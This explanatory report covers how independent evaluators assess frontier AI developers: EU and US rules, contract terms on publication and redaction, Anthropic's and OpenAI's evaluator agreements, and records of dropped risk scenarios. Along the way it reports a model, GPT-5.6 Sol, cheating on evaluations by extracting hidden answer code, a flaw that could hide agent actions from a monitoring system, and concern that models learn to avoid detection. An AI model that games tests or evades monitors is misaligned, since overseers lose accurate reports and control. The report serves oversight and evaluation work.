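The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms the models could cause. In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to give developers one way to show they comply. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta declined and has to show compliance by other means.

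Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory gives a Model Report to the AI Office by the time the signatory puts a model on the EU market. The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises these models. The report contains the developer's risk assessment and reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. It resembles a risk report, except that its main reader is a regulator.

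Signatories also commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test the model. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search early enough and still find no qualified evaluator. The Model Report must include any available reports by these evaluators, or links to them, as far as confidentiality obligations permit. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

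An evaluator whose report contradicts the developer can therefore expect the AI Office to receive both accounts, unless confidentiality prevents it. Under SB 53, by contrast, the state may receive only the developer's version. The Code does not separately require the developer to point out the conflict, so the regulator still has to notice it.

The public receives much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safety measures at a high level, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would weaken its safeguards. A developer could follow the Code in full and still publish a summary that omits an evaluator's objection.

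### Pending bills and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would bring outside assessors closer to judging the risk itself. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), describes federally licensed "independent verification organizations." The largest developers would have to hire one to assess whether their safety measures reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The organisation could find a developer's framework too weak even if the developer had followed it perfectly.

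The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In mid-September its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the shape of future AI legislation as unclear. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

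The bill could also remove existing duties. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress replaced the Illinois law without an equivalent publication rule, the duty to publish audits could disappear before the first audit took place. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a separate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws.

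California may strengthen its AI law, SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident and has since asked the state for stricter rules. One critic told Fortune (2026) that the added costs would fall on smaller developers and protect established companies from competition.

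Two other California bills, both from 2025, concern the assessors. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Neither proposal would by itself require a developer to publish an auditor's objections. Any bill that had not passed when the legislative session ended on 31 August 2026 has to start again, so it is worth checking whether either became law before relying on it.

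Executives of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but it is not legally enforceable. It covers internal controls, a board committee, and an external auditor or evaluator. A pledge to work with an auditor doesn't specify what the auditor examines, who may publish the findings, or what happens if the developer rejects them. A company could keep that pledge without publishing any of its auditor's report.

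### Whether any law compels publication of a dissenting analysis

None of these laws gives developers a general duty to publish analyses that disagree with their own assessment of a model's risk. The Illinois audit comes closest, but it covers only disagreements about compliance. EU food law, by contrast, requires public bodies to publish a joint account of certain scientific disagreements.

The earlier hacking example shows how much a developer could leave out. The developer measures 20%, and an outside evaluator measures 55%. Suppose the developer's framework promises stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 40%.

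In California, and in New York from 2027, the developer would publish a summary of its own result and state how far the evaluator was involved. The developer would have to include the 55% figure only if the evaluator's test counted as an assessment under the framework. It could not safely claim that the evaluator had confirmed its result. Under the EU Code, the AI Office would normally receive the evaluator's report, but the public summary might omit the figure.

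In Illinois, the outcome would depend on the framework's wording. If the developer had promised to act on the highest credible result, an auditor who found the evaluator's test credible could report a breach, and the developer would have to publish that finding. If the framework let the developer choose which test to rely on, the auditor could find that the developer had fully complied, without mentioning the 55%. A developer can therefore make published criticism less likely by writing a vaguer framework.

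The evaluator could still publish the figure if its agreement with the developer allowed it. None of the three state laws gives evaluators a right to publish, and the EU Code protects their control over their findings only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow.

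## Agreeing on publication rights before the assessment

An outside evaluator's contract with the developer mostly determines what the evaluator can tell the public. Reuters saw one contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its report without the developer's consent. In the hacking example, an evaluator with this contract might have to leave out its 55% figure.

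The developer and the evaluator should agree on publication terms before testing starts, when neither knows whether the findings will be favourable. Once the evaluator has found something embarrassing, the developer has a reason to want stricter terms, and it still controls the access the evaluator needs to finish the work. Charnock and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity, companies already agree on rules in advance with the testers they hire to attack their systems.

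### Who controls the conclusions

Editorial control is the right to decide a report's conclusions and wording. A contract can give this right to the evaluator and let the developer comment, or it can require the developer's approval of the text.

Requiring the developer's approval has some value when the developer and evaluator have not worked together before, because an evaluator that misunderstands an unfamiliar monitoring system may report a flaw that does not exist. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. But a right to correct factual errors would deal with most such mistakes, and a right of approval also lets a developer refuse a correct finding.

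When a developer has approved a report before publication, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator agreed with the developer or the developer removed the disagreement. The report should therefore state who had the final say over its contents. If it does not, and the evaluator appears to agree with the developer on every point, readers should give that agreement little weight.

A confidentiality clause can weaken the evaluator's control over its conclusions. Suppose a contract lets the evaluator conclude whatever it likes but defines everything it learns on the developer's premises as confidential. The evaluator could then publish its opinion but would need the developer's consent to publish the facts behind it. Negotiators should therefore read the definition of confidential information together with the clause on conclusions.

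Evaluators may also soften a report they control. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but said that a wish not to deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost." A contract can reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access for a fixed period whatever the evaluator finds, but the developer can still decline to renew it.

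### What the developer may redact

The broadest option is to let the developer remove any non-public information, as OpenAI could in the Hugging Face investigation. This is quick to negotiate and protects the developer against unforeseen leaks. But almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so the evaluator has to rely on the developer's restraint.

The alternative is to list the permitted grounds for removing information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a list in September 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, it would let a developer remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

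"Commercially sensitive" is the loosest of these grounds, because it can cover information that would hurt sales as well as information that rivals could copy. The contract could limit it to information that would help a competitor build or improve a product.

The contract should also settle what the evaluator may tell readers about redactions. It can forbid any mention of them, let the evaluator state whether they are material, or let the evaluator dispute them in public. A redaction is material if readers would need the removed text to check a conclusion. The developer loses little by letting the evaluator state whether redactions are material, because the evaluator can describe a redaction's effect without revealing what was removed.

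Two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show why this term matters. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could tell readers that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. From 21 July to 11 August, they also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

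Readers of that summary therefore cannot tell whether a missing detail was unimportant or whether OpenAI removed it. Most would not notice such a gap, so they should look for an explicit statement about redactions. METR put one at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report*, saying that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

### How long the developer has to comment

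A developer needs time to comment on the draft, but if there is no deadline, it can delay an unwelcome report indefinitely without formally blocking it. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a limited time to comment. The contract should also allow the evaluator to publish if the deadline passes without a reply.

The length of the developer's comment period depends partly on how often reports appear. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least one report per quarter. If the developer took two months to comment on each, readers would receive every report when the next was almost due. A short standard period, with an extension for named flaws that the developer is still fixing, would avoid most of this delay.

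The evaluator may also need time. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. After they noticed gaps in the data, OpenAI agreed to two more visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last one. A contract that gives the developer time to comment can also give the evaluator the right to return and check the developer's objections.

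Readers can often detect a bad publication term by comparing dates. METR and Redwood finished testing OpenAI's monitoring system on 11 August and published their summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks later. They had assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. The delay alone does not show that OpenAI held up the report, because OpenAI also had to patch the flaws. By the time readers learned about the weaknesses, the description of the system was three months old, and the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

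### Blocking publication and announcing the assessment

The contract also sets the least that the public will learn. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure.

| Level | What the public learns | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, including whether a review took place | Developers have the least to fear from taking part | The public cannot press the developer to act |
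| Statement that a review occurred | The developer, the purpose and the dates | The review is not entirely secret | Readers may mistake taking part for passing |
| Summary report | The scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | It takes less work and exposes less sensitive material | Readers cannot check the evidence |
| Detailed report | All of the above, plus the methods, evidence, reasoning and open questions | Outsiders can check the argument, and other developers can learn from it | It takes longer and may need more redactions |

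Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports. A summary can list assessors' unresolved disagreements beside the findings, but it doesn't give readers enough detail to judge which side has the better argument. The two sides may also disagree about what to include in a summary. For example, a developer might want to leave out an incident that exposed a serious weakness but caused no harm.

An exit clause lets the developer block publication of the findings. A contract with such a clause guarantees only a statement that a review occurred, even if it promises a detailed report.

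An exit clause also affects the reports that the developer allows to be published. An evaluator that knows the developer can block the whole report has a reason to soften one harsh finding to get the rest published. Readers of a published report should therefore ask whether the developer could have blocked it.

If a developer insists on an exit clause, the evaluator can ask for the right to announce that the developer has used it. Otherwise, readers who see only the assessment's purpose and dates cannot tell whether the report is late, was never planned, or was blocked by the developer. A narrower clause might let the developer postpone publication for a fixed period while it repairs a dangerous flaw.

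The two sides must also decide when to announce the assessment. A nervous developer may prefer to keep it secret until it is over, but announcing it before testing begins makes an unfavourable result harder to hide. The announcement can also include the main publication terms, so that readers know from the start whether to expect a report and who can change it. A bad term on timing is hard to detect from published reports, because a secret assessment may never produce one.

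Some findings are too sensitive to publish, and a developer may ignore others. For these cases, Charnock and colleagues suggest an escalation procedure. The evaluator would first report to a senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, it could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. Developers may resist this last step while assessments are voluntary, because a government could use the report to act against them. METR's published account of its March 2026 work at Anthropic described no such formal procedure, although Anthropic fixed one serious bug within 24 hours.

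The contract can also protect the evaluator with a "safe harbour" clause, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith testing and reporting within the agreed scope. It can preserve individual evaluators' right to report wrongdoing to the authorities as well. Evaluators without these protections may narrow their tests or soften their conclusions to avoid a lawsuit.

### Who pays

A developer can pay the evaluator directly, as developers will for the Illinois audits. The company that creates the risk then bears the cost, and evaluators can expand as demand grows. But an evaluator that depends on fees has a reason to keep its client happy. This conflict is worst when the fee depends on the result. According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluation, opposes such fees and any significant commercial ties to the developer.

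Donations, which fund METR, avoid this problem but may not provide enough money. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) appealed to donors and estimated that each of the organisation's main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Donors can also change their priorities. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient.

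That article proposes an AI Assessment Fund that all the leading developers would pay into, so that an evaluator would depend less on any single company. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial money. If the Forum's members also chose the evaluators, they could still favour lenient ones, so independent people would need to make that choice.

Besides money, the hope of a job at the developer or closeness to its staff may bias evaluators. Charnock and colleagues discuss waiting periods before an evaluator can join a company it has assessed, and rotation of evaluators between reviews. Both are difficult when few people are qualified, and rotation also loses knowledge of the developer's systems. Disclosing conflicts of interest is easier. Before accepting a client, and every year afterward, US audit firms must describe in writing any relationship that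 could affect their independence.

Developers have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside more than one company at once, according to Reuters, which would protect trade secrets. But if the rule applied to whole evaluation organisations, each would depend more on a single developer, and none could compare two companies first-hand.

A report should name whoever paid for the assessment and list the evaluator's other dealings with the developer. For example, Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, is owned by Accenture, which has separate business with Anthropic. Readers who were told only about the fee for Faculty's work would not know about that business.

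### What developers pledged and what they negotiated

Amodei made the first major pledge on 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that the team would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trained its models. The evaluators could publish their key findings without Anthropic's editorial control. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei conceding that Anthropic still chose what its own reports included and left out.

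Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence."

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions the same month, in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed. They asked for independent control over findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The first two were close to what the chief executives had just promised. Protection from retaliation matters because a developer can punish an evaluator without interfering with its report, for example by ending the evaluator's access.

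In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared losing trade secrets. Two people familiar with the contract negotiations said that, as of 5 October, both companies still wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

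Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, while new ones would need its approval. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

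The Reuters report relied on unnamed sources and described talks that were still under way. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that some evaluators would need its approval. OpenAI's description of its standard practice also did not match that summer's review of its monitoring system, in which the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions.

On 14 October, METR published its own proposals. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

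### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters described on 15 October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions in public. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

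METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when Anthropic announced the system. Six of its employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

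Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports and can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can describe the nature of a redaction and say whether it considers it justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

These terms closely match Amodei's pledge, but they did not guarantee that readers could check METR's work. Anthropic still removed much of the evidence from METR's November report. Because METR could discuss the redactions, readers at least learned that important evidence was missing.

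The first tier raises a more serious problem for anyone looking for disagreement. SecureBio's task in this tier is to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. If SecureBio rejects the chapter's conclusion, Anthropic can refuse to let it publish. Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid a harsh verdict, even if it doesn't act on that reason. Extending trust gradually makes sense for access to secrets, but it is harder to justify for conclusions about a report that Anthropic has already published.

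### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe what each will do:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
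- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement for another test of the monitoring system.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its main training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

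Goodfire's role is the furthest from independent assessment. Mowshowitz writes that it looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but readers should not treat it as an outside check on OpenAI's conclusions.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports. The reports will set out their methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions they could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

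A separate rule covers information from conversations with staff. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls an attestation, or if Apollo can establish the same fact independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the system's logs. If no logs exist, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation. Should OpenAI decline, Apollo can tell readers that it did and explain how this limits the assessment's conclusions.

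The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can misremember or speak about systems they do not run, and a casual remark should not become a published finding without a check. But staff often know things that nobody has written down, which Apollo cannot confirm from records. OpenAI therefore has the most control over the evidence that Apollo is least able to get elsewhere. Apollo's right to report a refusal limits this control, so readers of its reports should look for refusals and the conclusions they affect.

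OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore could not use this channel to raise a concern without management knowing.

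The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic and with those of the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (monitoring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | METR's own assessments, without Anthropic's approval | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | A broad summary |
| Permitted redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence | Sensitive information |
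| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Their nature, and whether they are justified | How they affect its conclusions | It could not disclose them independently |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff only | Some technical staff |

Critics argue that OpenAI's terms fall well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, accused the company of quietly abandoning the pledge. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements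 but agreed that they did not fulfil the pledge. He noted that OpenAI had presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and had not mentioned Altman's promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can ask for formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

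This reply defends the terms as a first step but does not show that they match the pledge. An ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without approval and read their messages. The scope is also narrower than in some of OpenAI's earlier work with outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended testing in which outside teams used their own methods to reach a claim. Apollo will instead assess four claims agreed in advance, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The published terms do not make clear whether Apollo could pursue a serious problem it found outside those claims.

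## Recording scenarios that were considered and dropped

Even an evaluator with full publication rights cannot report that a developer left out a scenario unless it knows about the omission. Assessors think of more scenarios than they can analyse, so they drop many early.

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Assessors usually drop scenarios between identification and analysis. Most risk management standards also call for recording and reporting throughout, but Ziosi and colleagues leave these tasks out to keep the paper's scope manageable. Nuclear engineers have decades of experience with both tasks.

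### How nuclear analysts screen scenarios

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accidents would happen at a nuclear plant and how severe they would be. Analysts start with a list of everything that could cause an accident, from a burst pipe to an aircraft crash. They cannot model every item in full, so they screen the list first.

The *PRA Procedures Guide*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1983, gives several grounds for dropping an external event such as a flood or a nearby explosion:

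- The event could do no more damage than events the plant's designers already prepared for.
- It is much rarer than another event on the list and could not have worse consequences.
- It cannot happen close enough to the plant to affect it.
- Another item on the list already includes it.

Analysts also drop events whose estimated frequency falls below a numerical cut-off. For each dropped event, they record the reason and the evidence. If an airport later opens near the plant, a reviewer can find the decision to drop aircraft crashes and reconsider it.

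A numerical cut-off can mislead when analysts apply it to one scenario at a time. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 100,000 a year, and analysts drop 100 scenarios that each have a 1 in 200,000 chance of happening in a year. Each decision follows the rule, but the chances add up to 1 in 2,000 a year, which is 50 times the cut-off.

This sum is the highest possible chance that at least one of the scenarios happens. It is almost exact if the scenarios are independent. If one cause tends to trigger several at once, the chance is lower, but the harm may be greater when they happen.

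The result also depends on how finely analysts divide the scenarios. With the same cut-off, they would keep a single scenario with a probability of 1 in 20,000 but drop all ten of its variants if each had a probability of 1 in 200,000. An assessor could therefore remove a risk from the assessment by splitting it into variants.

Analysts can avoid this by limiting the total. For example, if 100 dropped scenarios are each below 1 in 10 million, they add up to less than 1 in 100,000. Analysts can also lower the cut-off and see whether the answer changes. Under the American standard for nuclear risk assessment, they do this for accident sequences within the model, lowering the cut-off tenfold at a time until the last step changes the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 5%.

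AI assessors rarely have frequencies to add up. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. But if someone has kept a list of the dropped scenarios, assessors can still ask whether those scenarios could together change their conclusion.

A general argument can cover some scenarios that nobody analysed separately. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. This lowers the risk from every path to sabotage, including those nobody listed. They did not consider this argument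 enough on its own, so they also analysed the most salient paths individually.

If a general argument like this is wrong, the risk from all the remaining paths rises at once, so readers need to know which paths depend on it. The work with an internal team and METR also led Anthropic to revise its threat models substantially, and a record of scenarios would show readers what changed.

### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

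Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had assessed its Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, and reactors 1 to 4 stood 10 metres above sea level. In 2002, a Japanese government earthquake panel concluded that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the north-east coast. In 2008, engineers working for TEPCO applied this conclusion to the plant. They placed a model of an 1896 earthquake from further north off Fukushima and found that the water could reach about 15.7 metres.

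The interim report of the Japanese government's investigation committee, published in December 2011, describes how TEPCO responded to the estimate. Staff presented it in June 2008 to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years to build. On 31 July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the earthquake assumptions, and TEPCO left the plant's defences as they were. He and his colleagues regarded the estimate as hypothetical because there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima.

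In September 2009, TEPCO told the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, about a different estimate of roughly 9 metres, based on a tsunami in the year 869. TEPCO did not report the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami reached about 15 metres at the site and knocked out the power needed to cool the reactors, and three of them melted down.

Asking for more research was defensible. Experts disagreed about the 2002 conclusion, and in 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former executive. But TEPCO did not give the regulator the estimate, so the regulator could not judge whether the plant should wait for that research.

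If TEPCO had sent the regulator a record of the scenario in 2008, the regulator would have had more than two years to object instead of four days. It might still have done nothing, because a commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the regulator was too close to the industry. A sea wall might not have been ready in time, but watertight doors or generators on higher ground would probably have been quicker to install.

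### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

AI developers sometimes drop a whole category of scenarios. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards those capabilities require. In an early version, OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. The April 2025 version no longer tracks persuasion.

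The new version tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- People could not cause the same harm with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

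OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit these criteria and that many needed society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with them through rules against using its products for political manipulation, campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations. It also supported technical standards and state laws that help people trace where content came from. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators.

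In this explanation, OpenAI said what it dropped and how it planned to handle the risk instead, but not which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Severity was probably the main one, because OpenAI mentioned its definition of severe harm.

The framework explains more fully why OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks. Researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. OpenAI made these risks a "research category," which it continues to study and may track later, but it did not do the same for persuasion. Another research category, long-range autonomy, still covers part of the persuasion problem because OpenAI's definition includes social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving an attacker information or access.

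Fourteen months later, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments on how persuasive AI models are, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

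The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and ordinary crowd workers by 4.7. Debaters who had practised against the AI were still less persuasive than it was, but they matched it when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

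In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The participants were paid volunteers who typed messages to strangers, and £1 is a small amount. AI's effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up survey in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The researchers could no longer detect its effect on donations after about four and a half months.

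The study supports some of OpenAI's criteria for tracking persuasion but not others. It shows that researchers can measure persuasion, and AI that outperforms trained people could give a campaign abilities nobody had in 2021. But it does not show a path to thousands of deaths or comparable economic damage. Because the effects fade, some of the harm may also be reversible, though a vote or a decision to grant system access may have lasting consequences.

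OpenAI could therefore accept the study's results and still leave persuasion out of its framework. But outsiders cannot tell whether the study should have led OpenAI to reconsider, because OpenAI never stated what evidence would. It could clarify this now, because it said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

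### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Assessors may also analyse their data in several ways and publish only one result. METR (2026) instead published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The estimates differed because Sol often cheated on the tests. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup, so the result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

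| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that the first estimate puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is about 24 times as long as the first. If METR had published only the result of its standard method, readers would not have known how much depended on the choice of method.

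METR also said that none of the estimates was robust, but that it did not believe Sol could fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers can therefore see both the conflicting results and the reasons for METR's conclusion. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR said this did not change its conclusions.

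METR also said it would be more worried about future models if they showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### What a scenario register should contain

A scenario register lists the scenarios that assessors considered and what they decided about each. The table gives two sample entries for dropped scenarios. The first is invented and continues the earlier example in which a developer left out theft by an employee. The second shows how OpenAI could have recorded its decision on persuasion, with invented conditions for reopening it.

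| Field | Theft by an employee | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | An employee copies the model and sells it to a criminal group. | People use a model to change opinions or decisions on a scale that causes severe harm. |
| Who raised it | A government evaluator, in March 2026 | OpenAI, in its earlier framework |
| Reason dropped | Download limits would delay the theft for weeks and alert the security team. The developer estimates the chance at below 1 in 10,000 a year. | The harm would not meet the framework's definition of severe. |
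| Evidence that would reopen it | A test in which a staff account gets around the limits, or a real attempt at theft | A study showing lasting effects on important decisions, or a detailed path from persuasion to severe harm |
| What can be published | The scenario, who raised it and the general reason, but not how the limits work | The whole entry |

The reason for dropping a scenario should be specific enough for someone to challenge. A reviewer can check a claim about download limits, for example, but not the word "unlikely" on its own. When assessors drop a scenario, they should also write down the conditions for reopening it. If they wait until new evidence appears, the developer will have an interest in deciding that the evidence falls short.

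Every entry also needs a review date, because the original reason for dropping a scenario may not hold for a more capable model. A good time to review the register is before each major release.

The developer and the evaluator should write their first lists of scenarios separately. Otherwise, the evaluator may follow the developer's list and miss the same scenarios. Developers do overlook scenarios, as METR found when it reviewed one of Anthropic's arguments.

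Separate lists can also give a rough idea of how many scenarios both sides missed. Suppose the developer lists 40 scenarios and the evaluator lists 30, with 20 on both lists. The evaluator found half of the developer's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, there are 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different scenarios, so about 10 are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because both assessors tend to think of the most obvious scenarios.

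### Long lists and dangerous ideas

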